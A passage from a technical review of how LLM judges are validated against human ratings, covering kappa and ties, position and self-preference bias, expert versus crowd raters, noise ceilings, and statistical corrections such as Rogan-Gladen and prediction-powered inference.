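Some of this reshuffling is noise. All 21 judges have an MT-Bench kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, and neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. The standard error of each kappa would be about 0.014 if the 2,391 comparisons were independent, and it is probably larger because they come from only 80 questions.

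Llama's fall is too large to be noise. MT-Bench mostly measures whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether it can tell which answer is correct, which can require solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong mathematical answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 solved the problem first and was shown its solution while grading, it failed in 3 of 20. A judge's MT-Bench score is therefore poor evidence that it can grade mathematics or code.

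Norman and colleagues turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning where they could, to keep conditions comparable. Judges that reason before answering may do better, especially on JudgeBench.

### How much of the gap comes from ties

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its percentage agreement. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which is about one third when people choose the first answer, the second answer and a tie about equally often.

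Chance can't explain a gap that large. If chance agreement were one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77 rather than 0.51. Even with only two balanced labels, where chance agreement is one half, kappa would be 0.70.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties. The 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 means that the judge and the human agreed on 67.4% of all comparisons. Including ties lowers the figure by 17.5 points and correcting for chance lowers it by another 16.3, so about half of the "deflation" comes from comparing two different sets of items. The 2023 data fit this estimate, since 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49.

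RewardBench has no ties in its human labels, so it can serve as a check. With two balanced labels, the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the share of verdicts that disagree with the labels. GPT-5.4 disagreed with 6.0% of the labels, and its gap was 6.2 points.

Ties cause so much disagreement because LLM judges rarely declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-question conversations, including cases where both answers were poor. This does no harm if the judge is choosing between two drafts that people consider equally good, but a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one needs a judge that recognises a tie.

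A kappa of 0.51 also looks less disappointing when compared with human agreement on the same task. Two people agreed on 63% of comparisons for the first question and 67% for the follow-up, or kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. The best LLM judges are in the same range. MT-Bench can hardly separate strong judges from each other because people disagree too much about which answers are better.

### Position and length bias

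Position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, was severe in 2023. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair of answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart. Norman and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 17 judges, which changed their verdicts an average of 9.9% of the time on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and 17.3% of the time on JudgeBench.

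Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10, a combination Norman and colleagues call a "consistency–bias paradox". They ran all judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so a biased judge would mostly repeat its bias.

The exact size of the bias is less clear. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the order was swapped. Since every pair appeared in both orders, those changes can move the share by at most 9.5 points. The reported bias is 19.2 points, so the calculation probably includes ties too. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret.

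Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, also found that judges can score consistently while agreeing only weakly with people. Nine people and two small LLM judges scored 300 answers from GPT-2, an early and weak model. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score in all three runs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively.

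Zheng and colleagues provided early evidence on whether LLM judges favor longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has become small, at least under the single set of instructions they used. But these correlations are suspiciously low. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge with no length bias would typically show a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. Good answers are often longer, so a fair judge might well show a positive correlation.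 Presenting each pair in both orders may have cancelled the effect in the calculation. Repeating the padded-list test on recent judges would give better evidence.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish whether LLM judges favour their own answers.

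More recent results show self-preference more clearly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, even those whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did.

A judge may show this preference because it recognises its own writing, because it applies the same standard when it writes and when it grades, or because it can't tell which answer is right. Two studies from 2026 try to separate self-preference from differences in quality and ability.

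In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference using only pairs of equally good answers. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models, and two other LLMs scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They calculated how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. They included only judges that picked the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality.

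More capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more so. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced this bias by 31.5% on average. The study's definition of equal quality is a weakness. The two LLMs that scored the answers differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point limit for calling two answers equal, so many supposedly equal pairs probably were not. A strong model that chose its own slightly better answer would then look biased.

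Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges that seem to prefer their own answers are just confused. A model that answers a question wrongly probably found it hard, and may also have trouble recognising the right answer. The researchers therefore compared how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a correct one with how likely it was to choose another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the difference as self-preference. For tasks without a correct answer, they used other models' verdicts to decide which answer was worse.

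The paper applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and 9 datasets, and about half of the reported biases were no longer statistically significant. It is inconsistent about how much of the total effect disappears. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but the abstract uses the same figure for the results that remained significant.

On questions from AlpacaEval, large Qwen 2.5 judges favoured their own answers, while small ones were mostly guessing. The raw error rates made the larger models seem fairer, because the chance that a judge preferred its own worse answer fell steadily with size, from 49.8% for the smallest of six models to 22.3% for the largest. After subtracting the comparison with other models' answers, the bias was −0.2 points for the smallest model and 11.9 points for the largest. This agrees with the finding by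 Yang, Hu and colleagues that capable judges are not necessarily fair, although it comes from one older family of models.

If a model on a leaderboard is also the judge, its own rank will tend to be too high, whether it recognises its answers or just gives higher scores to their style. Leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own answers removes the direct advantage.

### Comparing models of similar quality

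Small biases matter most when two models are nearly equal, which is also when judges agree least with people. In the MT-Bench data, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans 70% of the time on closely matched pairs of models and nearly 100% on very unequal pairs.

Xu and colleagues examined the same problem in model rankings. Developers usually validate an automatic test by showing that it ranks models in much the same order as Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS website where members of the public compare anonymous answers. The validation set includes both weak and strong models, but in daily work developers compare versions of one model that may differ by a point or two. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated Kendall's correlation using only pairs of models that scored within a small margin of each other on the automatic test, a margin similar to the improvements that recent papers report.

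| Automatic test | Correlation, all pairs | Margin | Correlation, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 points | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.869 means that AlpacaEval and the public ranked about 93% of pairs in the same order. A correlation of 0.196 means they agreed on about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. A one-point improvement on AlpacaEval is therefore little evidence that people would prefer the new model.

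Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the public's ranking of two close models is uncertain too. The calculation treats the Arena order as correct, a problem that soft pairwise accuracy addresses in translation. Some correlations also rest on very few pairs. MixEval-Hard's correlation of −1.0 within a margin of 0.3 points probably reflects only a handful of comparisons. The results show that these tests can't reliably rank close models, but not how much of the error comes from the judge.

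The design of the test also contributes. AlpacaEval compares every model with a single reference model, a version of GPT-4. If the reference beats two weak models on every question, both score zero and the test can't rank them. Xu and colleagues found this weakness even with human judges. When they used public votes to rank models by win rate against one reference model at a time, the rankings correlated at only 0.40 to 0.58 with the official Arena ranking. The correlation was lowest when the reference was the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses.

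Comparing each model with several references instead of one may help. WildBench, a test that uses three references, had a correlation of 0.455 on close pairs, while each reference used alone had a correlation between −0.43 and 0. But this analysis included only 21 models, and using three references also triples the number of comparisons. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, the results did not consistently improve.

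### HealthBench's check against physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, uses a grader model, originally GPT-4.1, to decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. To test graders, OpenAI released 29,511 of these decisions from 3,671 conversations, each decision labeled by two to five physicians.

*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, reports this test for a different grader, Gemma-4-31B. The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which gives the rarer label equal weight. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while physicians scored 0.672 against the other physicians who had labelled the same answer. By this measure, Gemma agrees with a physician at least as well as another physician does.

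Yet the same grader, Gemma, scored gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points above OpenAI's published figure on the full benchmark and 11.6 points above it on the hard questions. Even at low reasoning effort, the model scored higher with Gemma as grader than OpenAI reported for it at high effort, so *MeditronFO* attributes the difference to the grader.

Both results can be true because an F1 score doesn't show whether errors mostly go in one direction. Suppose two graders each get 900 of 1,000 decisions right. One makes 50 errors in each direction and leaves the average score unchanged. The other marks 100 unmet criteria as met and raises the score by 10 points. A constant correction would not solve the problem for Gemma, because the size of its error varied by type of criterion. *MeditronFO* draws the safe conclusion, comparing models only under the same grader.

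### What a sound validation reports

Most researchers who use LLM judges don't report checking them against human labels. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several LLMs to extract information from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analysed the 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using LLM judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. In 2025, 16% compared the judge with human ratings. If that is a share of all that year's papers, about one in three that used a judge validated it.

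The researchers also checked their automated method on a sample of 90 papers, and people agreed with it on whether a validation was present in 88.9% of them. Some of the papers without a validation may have relied on a judge that others had already validated, but a good result on one task can be weak evidence of how a judge will do on another, as Llama 3.3 70B shows.

Norman and colleagues propose five minimum requirements. Researchers should report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside percentage agreement, present each pair in both orders, and repeat the judgements at least three times. They should also use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, and check that a highly repeatable judge has a position bias below 0.10.

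The position check should report how often a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, because average position bias can be low even when many verdicts change. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but it changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs after a swap. Its errors favoured the first answer about as often as the second, so they cancelled out in the average. Some of these changes may have been random, since MiniMax was also among the least repeatable judges. Whatever their cause, they matter to a user who needs the right verdict on a particular pair.

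Printing the full table of counts also shows how often the judge and the human raters each declared a tie. A second table comparing pairs of human raters on the same items shows how much agreement is realistic to expect from the judge.

As in translation, researchers need to report agreement on individual answers as well as on the ranking of systems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a case from dialogue evaluation where the system rankings had a perfect Spearman correlation, but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

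Results for each criterion matter because a good overall result can hide a weak result on one criterion. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that judges matched people reasonably well on overall quality but poorly on narrower criteria such as fluency. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries that eight people had also rated. They looked for ratings that were unusually far from what a statistical model predicted, given the quality of the summary and the strictness of each rater. By this measure, 74.7% of the ratings for factual consistency with the article were hard for the LLMs and 50.8% were hard for people. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for the LLMs and 57.3% for people. A team therefore can't assume that the cases people find easy are safe to leave to a judge, at least with models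 of this size.

A validation needs an error margin. Suppose a team compares its judge with a physician on 100 answers, about half of them unsafe, and they agree on 85. Kappa is 0.70, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, so the judge could be mediocre or very good. With 400 answers and the same rate of agreement, the interval narrows to between 0.63 and 0.77.

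## Whose judgement counts as the standard

A judge's measured agreement with people depends on which people the researchers asked. The human labels in HealthBench come from physicians, while those in MT-Bench come mostly from graduate students. If two groups rate the same answers differently, a judge can't agree closely with both.

Researchers often choose raters based on cost. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), most recent datasets for checking automatic scorers of summaries use crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, because they work quickly. One team collected 7,000 ratings in a day. The paper also cites a 2022 review that found that only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control.

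### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few datasets that allow a direct comparison of expert and crowdworker ratings. It contains summaries of the same 100 news articles by 16 systems, 1,600 in total. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the experts' average ratings and the crowdworkers' was close to 0.

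Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined how this affects the validation of an LLM judge. Qwen2.5 32B scored every summary on the four qualities. The table shows the Pearson correlations between these scores and each panel's average.

| Ratings compared | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
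| Judge and crowd | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

A researcher would call this judge fairly good if they had only the expert ratings, but useless if they had only the crowd ratings. The gap can't be due to a weak judge, because the experts' ratings predict the crowd's no better than the judge's do. Narayanan also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

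The crowdworkers also agree with one another. The reliability of their average rating is about 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts' average on coherence, so a researcher who checked only reliability would accept both panels.

Narayanan found the difference by calculating how much of the variation in ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. This share, called η² (eta squared), is the variance of the 16 systems' average ratings divided by the variance of all the ratings. It is 0 if every system has the same average, and 1 if ratings differ between systems but never between summaries from the same system. Random ratings would give about 0.009, since averages differ a little by chance. The share was 0.18 to 0.34 for the experts' ratings and 0.32 to 0.45 for the judge's, but only 0.006 to 0.012 for the crowd's. The crowd's ratings therefore contain almost no information about which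 system is better, which is what most people would use the benchmark to find out.

It is less clear what the crowd's ratings do measure. Narayanan concludes that they vary mainly by source article, but the article accounts for only 11% to 16% of the variation, and chance alone would produce about 6%. Since the reliability is 0.83, roughly two thirds of the variation must come from something about individual summaries that crowdworkers agree on but that is unrelated to the system, the summary's length or the experts' opinion. A mix-up in the data could produce this strange pattern. If somebody had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the workers would still agree with one another, but the differences between systems would disappear. Narayanan verified the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, which would not reveal such a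 mistake. There is no direct evidence of one, but it would be worth rereading the summaries with the most extreme crowd ratings.

Even if the data are sound, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, while the experts rated twice and could see one another's first ratings the second time. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Narayanan says the results don't establish which panel is right or why the two differ. The study also covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan audited, only SummEval allowed this check on single outputs. Most of the others lack two separate groups of raters, and some have merged the ratings or removed the raters' identities.

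Other studies have found similar results. Cong and colleagues used the same summaries with models from several developers. For the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the LLMs' and the raters' estimates of quality was 0.41 with all eight raters and 0.69 with only the three experts. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues reported in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently, and that some automatic metrics agreed better with the professionals.

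### The ceiling that noisy ratings set

Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would not correlate perfectly with human ratings, because the ratings contain random error. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, defines the ceiling as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives it for the average of n raters:

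$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{variance of one rater's error}}}$$

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the panel's average rating. It is 0.79 for the SummEval experts' coherence ratings, so the ceiling is √0.79 = 0.89. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.568 by this ceiling gives 0.64, an estimate of how well the judge would correlate with expert ratings free of random error. The same correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033, because it corrects for random error, not for the difference between the crowd's standard and the experts'.

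More raters raise the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

One SummEval expert has a reliability of 0.56 for coherence, which puts the ceiling at 0.75. With ten such experts, the ceiling would be 0.96. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, but the SummEval experts saw one another's ratings. If one expert persuaded the others of something wrong, the formula would count their shared error as reliable signal, so their true ceiling may be lower than 0.89.

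A judge can match an individual expert and still be far below the ceiling. For relevance, the judge's correlation with the expert average was 0.594 and one expert's correlation with the other two was 0.595, while the ceiling was 0.845. A single expert's ratings contain random error too, so matching one expert is easier than measuring quality as well as the data allow.

### Separating clear items from disputed ones

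*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an overall agreement score can make an AI judge look as good as a person when clear and disputed items are scored together. In one of the paper's datasets, MNLI, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet label each item 20 times and took its most common answer. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between individual people, and between the people's majority label and the judge's label.

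| Items | Share of items | Between people | Human majority and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other. But on the clear items, where mistakes are hardest to excuse, its agreement with people is well short of perfect.

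Disputed items make a judge look better than it is, because it can hardly do worse on them than the people did. If two people give opposite yes-or-no answers, any third answer, even a coin toss, matches exactly one of them. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents design software, two reviewers each decided whether an answer met a criterion in the same 852 cases. They agreed with each other in 89.6% of cases, and a single LLM judgement agreed with a reviewer in 89.9%. The majority of nine LLM judgements matched the reviewers in 95.8% of the 763 cases where they agreed with each other, which leaves about 32 errors. In the other 89 cases, it had to match one reviewer and contradict the other. Its average agreement with the two was therefore 91%, and even matching them in all 763 undisputed cases would have raised that only to 95%.

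The 1.00 in the MNLI table is an unfair target because Elangovan and colleagues selected those items for perfect agreement among the five people. A sixth person would probably disagree with the five sometimes. A better comparison would use a person whose labels were not used to sort the items. The first row is biased in the judge's favour, because it compares individual people with each other but the judge's majority with the human majority, and majorities are less noisy.

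Sorting by certainty is still useful because people and LLMs tend to make different kinds of mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues point out that chance-corrected coefficients such as alpha were designed for random errors. An LLM, however, often repeats the same error. For example, Norman and colleagues found position bias in highly repeatable judges.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Even one person may think that two labels are equally defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because an item lacks context, such as who is speaking, or because the instructions don't fully define a word such as "toxic". Most rating tasks force people to choose one label. The alternative is to let them select every label that could reasonably apply, which gives a response set.

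An evaluation can rank the wrong judge higher if it makes people and judges give each item a single label. Suppose that, of 100 comments, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably be called either. People who have to choose call the 30 harmless. Judge A interprets every comment as people do, but calls the 30 toxic when it has to choose. Judge B considers the 30 plainly harmless and mislabels 10 of the clear comments. On forced-choice labels, Judge B agrees with people on 90 comments and Judge A on 70, so B looks better. But if a website wants to hide every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, and the judges can give both labels, Judge A makes the right decision on all 100 comments and Judge B on only 60.

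Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover raters' response sets from forced-choice labels only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it has an option for every combination of labels a rater might accept. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same data. In the example, a "maybe" option would make the task fully specified if raters were instructed to use it whenever both "toxic" and "harmless" were reasonable.

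In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an example on toxic comments from an earlier version of the study, which tested eight LLMs, Mistral Small's decisions were the most consistent with people's, but it ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, although its consistency was 30% worse than Mistral Small's.

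These results rest partly on hypothetical human answers. The datasets contained only forced-choice labels from people, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of probabilities based on the LLMs, which they could test in both formats. For the fluency of summaries, the probabilities ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the LLM. The study therefore shows how badly forced choice can mislead but not how often it does, which could be measured by collecting response sets from people.

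A team that already has forced-choice labels can still use them. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items and using them to estimate the missing response sets worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of people's answers with the judge's, instead of comparing only the most common answers.

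### Testing whether a judge can replace one person

A team may simply need to know whether to use an LLM instead of hiring another rater. An accuracy of 0.6 doesn't settle this, because a person might do no better on the same task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the judge with each human rater in turn. It works as follows:

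1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The team leaves out one person and, for each item, measures how closely that person and the judge each agree with the remaining people.
3. It calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the fact that LLM labels are cheaper.
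5. The team repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose a physician and the judge are each compared with the other physicians on 100 answers. The physician is closer to them on 20, the judge is closer on 15, and they tie on 65, so the judge does at least as well on 80% of answers and the physician on 85%. With a margin of 0.2, which Calderon and colleagues use for experts, the judge wins against this physician (p = 0.007 before the correction). With the 0.1 they use for crowdworkers, it doesn't (p = 0.2). A judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it is compared with, so a pass means little unless the team reports the margin.

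Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or on the expert ratings in SummEval. With four examples, two passed on SummEval. Results also differed within the dataset of skin lesion images, where all the LLMs tested passed on features of colour but struggled with features of shape.

GPT-4o's failure on the MT-Bench sample is weak evidence that it was worse than an expert, because a judge can fail this test when there is too little data. The sample had 120 comparisons and only about two experts for each, which usually left a single person as the standard. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. The result may therefore be consistent with the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, although it seems to contradict it.

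The test also requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if there is strong evidence that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 LLMs, judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations with a step-by-step prompt, and in 47% when each judge's best prompt was counted. Passing was easier in the second case because each judge had several chances.

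Both tests become less meaningful when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass when agreement between people was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets on preferences between generated images, videos or voices fall below 0.2.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

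If 70% of raters call each of a chatbot's answers safe and 30% call it unsafe, taking the majority label gives an unsafe rate of 0%. That figure is right if the 30% were clicking carelessly, but badly wrong if they belong to a group that the answers insult in a way other people don't notice.

Researchers who average out disagreement between people want one correct label for each item. Omar and colleagues argue that most uses of human labels, such as training and comparing models, need such a label, so the important part of the ratings is what people have in common. Some of their evidence is from a set of photographs with known labels, where the average person was right 94% of the time and disagreement was mostly error. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Calderon and colleagues'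 test is based on a similar view of what makes a good judge. They prove that the best possible judge for tasks with categories always predicts the majority vote.

Researchers who want to keep disagreement between raters argue that qualities such as toxicity may have no single correct label. A judge that always predicts the majority label would then get a perfect score while hiding the minority's view. Omar and colleagues accept this for studies where people's different perspectives matter. For those studies, they propose running their test separately for each group of raters. They also propose failing judges that raise agreement too much, as well as those that lower it, because overstating agreement is also an error.

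They tried the first change on DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety by people from 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four LLMs passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. This may reflect a real difference in what these raters consider unsafe, but a smaller group also provides less data, and requiring 13 passes gives a judge more chances to fail. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.20, the recommended minimum.

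A team can start to find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking the same people again, since Elangovan and colleagues note that random errors don't reproduce. If people change their answers, averaging more ratings will help. If they keep their answers but understood the instructions differently, the team should rewrite the instructions or allow several labels. If they understood the instructions and still disagree, the team can't use statistics to decide whose view should count. For a medical chatbot, physicians should decide whether a dose is dangerous, while patients can better judge whether they understood the warning. Averaging all the ratings together would give the larger group more influence over both questions.

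## Using a few human labels to correct an automated scorer

Once a team has decided whose ratings to trust, it can use them to correct the judge's scores as well as to check them. If physicians label a few hundred answers, the team can see how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, and remove that error from the judge's overall rate. The calculation treats the physicians' labels as the truth, so any errors in them carry over into the corrected rate.

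### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. Suppose the medical team's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and 20% of the chatbot's answers really are unsafe. Out of 100 answers, the judge flags 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and 16 of the 80 safe ones, so it reports 34% unsafe. In general,

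$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.34 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.14}{0.70} = 0.20$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often.

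A judge also multiplies differences in the true unsafe rate by J. If a new version of the chatbot cuts the true rate from 20% to 10%, the judge's rate falls only from 34% to 27%, which is 0.7 times the real drop. False alarms inflate the judge's rate most when unsafe answers are rare. This judge would report about 21% for a chatbot whose true rate is 1%.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. Suppose the judge labels 500 answers, and physicians label another 200 random answers that the judge also scores. The physicians find 40 unsafe answers and 160 safe ones. The judge labeled 36 of the unsafe answers as unsafe and 128 of the safe answers as safe. These counts match the true error rates exactly, but the team can't know that, and a different sample of 160 safe answers could easily give a specificity of 77% or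 83% instead of 80%.

Lee and colleagues therefore use a standard error with three sources of uncertainty:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here p is the flagged rate among the n judged answers and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ safe answers and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ unsafe ones. In the example, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 10% to 30%. Treating the error rates as exactly known would understate the standard error as 3.0 points. Having the judge label more answers would shrink only the first term, so the standard error could not fall below 3.9 points.

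In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% intervals from uncorrected judge labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

But a valid interval can still be too wide to justify using the judge. The 200 physician labels alone have a standard error of only 2.8 points, so the team in this example would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found that this was also true of all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help on AlpacaEval.

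The same uncertainty affects safety certification. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit while keeping the risk of certifying an unsafe model at about 5%. Suppose the limit is 10% unsafe answers. Given its error rates, the judge would flag 27% of answers from a chatbot exactly at that limit. The test sets its cut-off below 27% to allow for chance in both the judged answers and the estimates of the judge's error rates. With the same numbers of answers as before, the cut-off is 21.2%, so the team can certify a chatbot only if its corrected rate is below 1.8%. A similar test on the 200 physician labels alone would pass a chatbot with an observed rate of up to 6.5%.

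The 5% in Feng and colleagues' guarantee is approximate, especially when the labelled set contains few unsafe answers. They call the guarantee finite-sample, but their theorem contains an error term that disappears only as the number of labels grows.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the average of the judge's labels on the answers that no human has labelled, then adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) on the answers that both have labelled. In the example, the judge's rate is 34% on the 500 answers without human labels. On the other 200, the physicians' rate is 20% and the judge's is 34%, a difference of −14 points, so the corrected rate is 34 − 14 = 20%. Survey statisticians have long used the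 same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge's labels count:

$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \times \text{judge's average}_{\,\text{unlabelled}} + \text{average of }(\text{human} - \lambda \times \text{judge})_{\,\text{labelled}}$$

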